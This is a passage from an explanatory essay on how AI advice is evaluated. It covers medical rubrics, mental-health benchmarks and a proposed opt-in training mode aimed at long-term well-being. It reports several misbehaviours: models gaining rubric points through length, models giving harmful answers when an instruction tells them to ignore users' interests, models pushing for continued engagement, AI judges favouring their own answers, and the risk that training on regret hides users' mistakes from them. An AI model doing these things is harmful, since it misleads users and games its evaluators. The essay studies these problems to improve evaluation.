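Experts can also write the rubrics that AI judges apply. For OpenAI's medical test HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 is used to check which criteria an answer meets. Its results match physicians' judgments about as often as physicians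 agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

Models have improved quickly on this test. In OpenAI's results, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and o3 scored 59.8%. By April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1 were outscoring physicians writing without AI help. Part of that lead may come from thoroughness, since a busy physician can leave out points that a rubric lists. OpenAI added a penalty to a later version, HealthBench Professional, to stop models from gaining points through length. Onyeije (2026) reports the penalty as 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 5.9 points.

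A rubric can miss serious mistakes that its writers didn't anticipate. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one medical error into each of a set of answers written by o3 and scored both versions. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no difference to the score. On HealthBench, the most common result was a tie. Counting each tie as half a win, the original answer beat the altered one 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

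The rubrics did better on errors that physicians could foresee, such as telling someone with urgent symptoms to wait. They often missed wrong doses and wrong thresholds for treatment, because a rubric would have to list the correct number in advance. Farrow and colleagues then checked claims against web searches in 380 pairs that had tied. This caught the inserted error about 78% of the time, but it also flagged a claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong too.

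Training with a rubric gives a model no incentive to avoid errors that the rubric doesn't penalize. A rubric's weights also reflect a judgement about what matters most, and *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for giving no clear rationale for its weights.

OpenAI used clinicians' judgement more directly in its October 2025 changes to ChatGPT. It wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour in sensitive conversations and had outside mental health experts review the guides. Clinicians also wrote model answers and rated the results. OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways.

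| Subject | Fall in undesired answers in ChatGPT traffic | Fall in undesired answers, judged by clinicians | Automated test: answers that followed the guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

On the automated test, failures fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, much more than the clinicians found. The comparison isn't exact, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated test compared it with an earlier GPT-5. The automated judge may also give higher scores to a model trained on the same guides the judge applies, and clinicians don't always agree on what a good answer is.

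All three measures assess what ChatGPT wrote. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AI over real people, and the model replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". The reply is kind and sensible, but OpenAI doesn't report whether users who get such replies see their friends more often.

The conversations these guides cover are also rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.01% show signs of psychosis or mania. The guides usually wouldn't cover a question about a missed wedding, although poor advice on ordinary quarrels may affect many more people.

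Clinicians have started to test longer conversations, in which signs of risk can appear gradually. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes mPACT, a test in which trained psychologists talk to a chatbot using scenarios that clinicians wrote. Its maker, Mpathic, also earns money by advising the leading AI companies on improving their models, which gives it relevant experience but makes it less independent.

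### Scoring models on well-being

Other tests cover well-being more broadly. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the Flourishing AI Benchmark to score 28 models on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 70% of the 1,229 questions, many taken from existing exams, have a correct answer, and the rest ask for advice. AI judges, told to act as experts in each field, score the advice using 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is actionable.

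The highest score was 72 out of 100, for o3. The overall score is a geometric mean, so one weak area lowers it considerably. Faith was o3's weakest area, at 43, and without it the model would have scored 78. Hilliard and colleagues based most of the seven areas on a measure from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. They added faith and supported the choice with research from the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Tyler VanderWeele, who developed the Harvard measure, regards religious community as a route to flourishing rather than one of its basic components.

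The character scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini scored 85% on open questions about character but 6% on a multiple-choice test of moral judgement. Guessing would score about 25% because the test has four options, so the 6% probably reflects trouble with the format more than poor moral judgement. That result still lowered the model's character score to 34. In the scoring of advice, an answer that is useless because it defers to someone else gets the same minimum score as a harmful one, so Answer C to the wedding question could score zero.

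HumaneBench, from a group called Building Humane Technology, tests whether a simple instruction can make a model act against its users' interests. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* describes 800 scenarios, including pressure in an unhealthy relationship and a teenager's worries about body image. Fifteen models were tested under their default settings, with an instruction to support well-being, and with an instruction to ignore it. According to ForkLog, the models behaved acceptably by default, but two thirds began to give harmful answers when told to disregard people's interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably.

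GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also two of the three judges, and AI judges may favour their own answers. The result is still useful for assessing companion apps, whose developers can give a model such instructions without users seeing them. It is less useful for assessing ordinary ChatGPT or Claude conversations.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the most detailed of these tests. ImpactBench checks simulated conversations for 460 helpful and 349 harmful behaviours. One AI plays a teenage or adult user, and another judges the transcript. Ten models showed the helpful behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 53.1% of the time. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time.

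Longer conversations revealed failures that a single answer would not. In one, a model gave balanced advice about a job offer, but when the user pressed for a definite answer, it said to turn the offer down. A model could likewise begin with Answer B and end with Answer A.

Outside experts provided 297 ratings on 18 of the behaviours. The majority agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of cases, but agreement among the experts was low for some behaviours (alpha as low as 0.121). The experts judged whether a behaviour occurred, not whether it helps or harms anyone.

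None of these three scores comes from following real users. MIT Media Lab says its scores don't measure effects on users, and calls linking them to real outcomes "an essential next step". Researchers could do this by running the tests on models from the longer trials. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health between people who used friendly models for a month and people who used impersonal ones. If ImpactBench gave those models very different scores, the difference might still predict attachment, but it would be a poor predictor of emotional health over that period.

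### Making later outcomes the target

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) that developers should train models for those outcomes. They accept that immediate preferences work well for tasks such as coding or summarizing, where people can quickly judge an answer, but not for advice about relationships or difficult decisions. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep users satisfied and coming back. Anderson and colleagues therefore want providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being.

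Success in this mode would mean less regret, progress towards the user's goals, more accurate beliefs or better relationships. Users who opted in would answer questions days or weeks later. Providers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only after checking that they measured something meaningful. Anderson and colleagues have proposed this mode but haven't built or tested it.

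The main technical difficulty is deciding how much credit one answer deserves for a result that comes much later. Suppose the user who skipped the wedding reports a month later that things with the sister are better. By then the user may have had 30 more conversations with the model and taken a friend's advice, or the sister may have called first.

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the model personal information raised later well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. If Answer B had the same advantage over Answer A, then by a rough calculation a random person who got B would end up better off than a random person who got A only 51.4% of the time. Following up one person from each group would provide almost no evidence about which answer was better. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 6,300 people in each group. A large company could find that many people to compare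 two versions of a model, but not for every answer it wanted to label.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal. The easiest to obtain rewards features of a single answer that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. It would favour Answer B over Answer A without any follow-up. But it is another expert rubric, and researchers would still have to show that these features lead to better outcomes.

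A more expensive signal uses a value model, which predicts from a partial conversation how things will eventually turn out. Training can then reward each turn for improving the prediction. Anderson and colleagues mention a standard method for this, potential-based shaping, which adds the following reward at turn $t$:

$$F_t = \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the predicted outcome given the conversation so far, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later results. With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), an answer that raises the predicted chance of a good outcome from 40% to 55% gets an extra reward of 0.15. Each prediction is added at one turn and subtracted at the next, so if the final prediction is set to zero, the extra rewards help the model learn the best behaviour faster without changing which behaviour is best overall.

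That guarantee holds only if training also uses the real outcome. If few users answer the follow-up and the developer relies on predictions instead, the value model becomes another reward model, with errors that training can exploit.

Whole conversations can be ranked by whether they left people with less regret or more clarity. This avoids dividing the credit between turns, but it is the hardest signal to collect because it requires outcome data from many users over time.

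Regret is a questionable training target. In Anthropic's data, people who had adopted false beliefs mostly expressed no regret. A user who believes Answer A and never learns that the sister was hurt may feel no regret either, while someone who follows Answer B and has a painful phone call might wish they hadn't. Training to minimize regret could therefore favour answers that keep people from finding out they were wrong, just as the dishwasher customer never learned about the cheaper model. It would help to also measure whether the user's beliefs are accurate and how the relationship is faring, though the sister might have to answer some of the questions.

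Follow-ups also raise privacy concerns, which Anderson and colleagues would address by collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who have agreed to it. But the people who agree will differ from those who don't. Shi and colleagues found that AI support beat human support only among people who had wanted an AI, so the new mode could look better than it is because it attracts people who want to be challenged. To measure its effect, a company could randomly assign people who sign up to get the mode either immediately or a few weeks later.

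### Whether a well-being mode would be paternalistic

A model that raises the sister's feelings when a user asks for reassurance seems to put its developer's view of a good life ahead of what the user wants. Anderson and colleagues take this objection seriously and propose that users choose among roles, such as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. When the model disagrees, it would briefly explain why, using the user's goals or the evidence. The user could overrule it or switch roles at any time.

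This largely answers the objection that the model overrides people. Someone who chooses a coach has asked to be challenged, just as people ask a friend to hold them to a plan. If a user has said they want to stay close to their sister, the coach can point out that silence may not help. A user who insists on reassurance can still get it. The ordinary mode also reflects a choice, because its developer decided to train it on immediate approval.

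The reply is less convincing about who defines well-being. A user can choose a coach without knowing whether its developer values independence over family loyalty, or counts faith as part of a good life. Anderson and colleagues want providers to publish what each mode is optimized for and how they evaluate it. That would help auditors and some users, but few people could tell how those choices affected a particular answer. The model's explanation may not reveal this either, because it can cite the user's goals even when the advice favours the kind of life rewarded in training. Anderson and colleagues concede that opt-in design doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels can still steer people, and they want those audited too.

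The user's consent also doesn't settle how the model should treat the sister. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people. Such limits may be reasonable, but they are justified by fairness to the sister and not by the user's choice, so a right to overrule the model can't apply to them in the same way.

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a version without this kind of choice. The system could switch a ChatGPT conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic to a different model, one message at a time. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". The case for stepping in uninvited is much stronger when someone may be suicidal than when they are sad about missing a wedding. Telling users about the switch and the reason for it would be an obvious improvement by Anderson and colleagues'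 standards.

Making the mode optional lets people refuse it, but limits how many it can help. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice, over half picked the agreeable chatbot. Many of the people who rely most on reassurance may never turn on a mode that questions them, so developers would still need to reduce unwarranted agreement in the default model.
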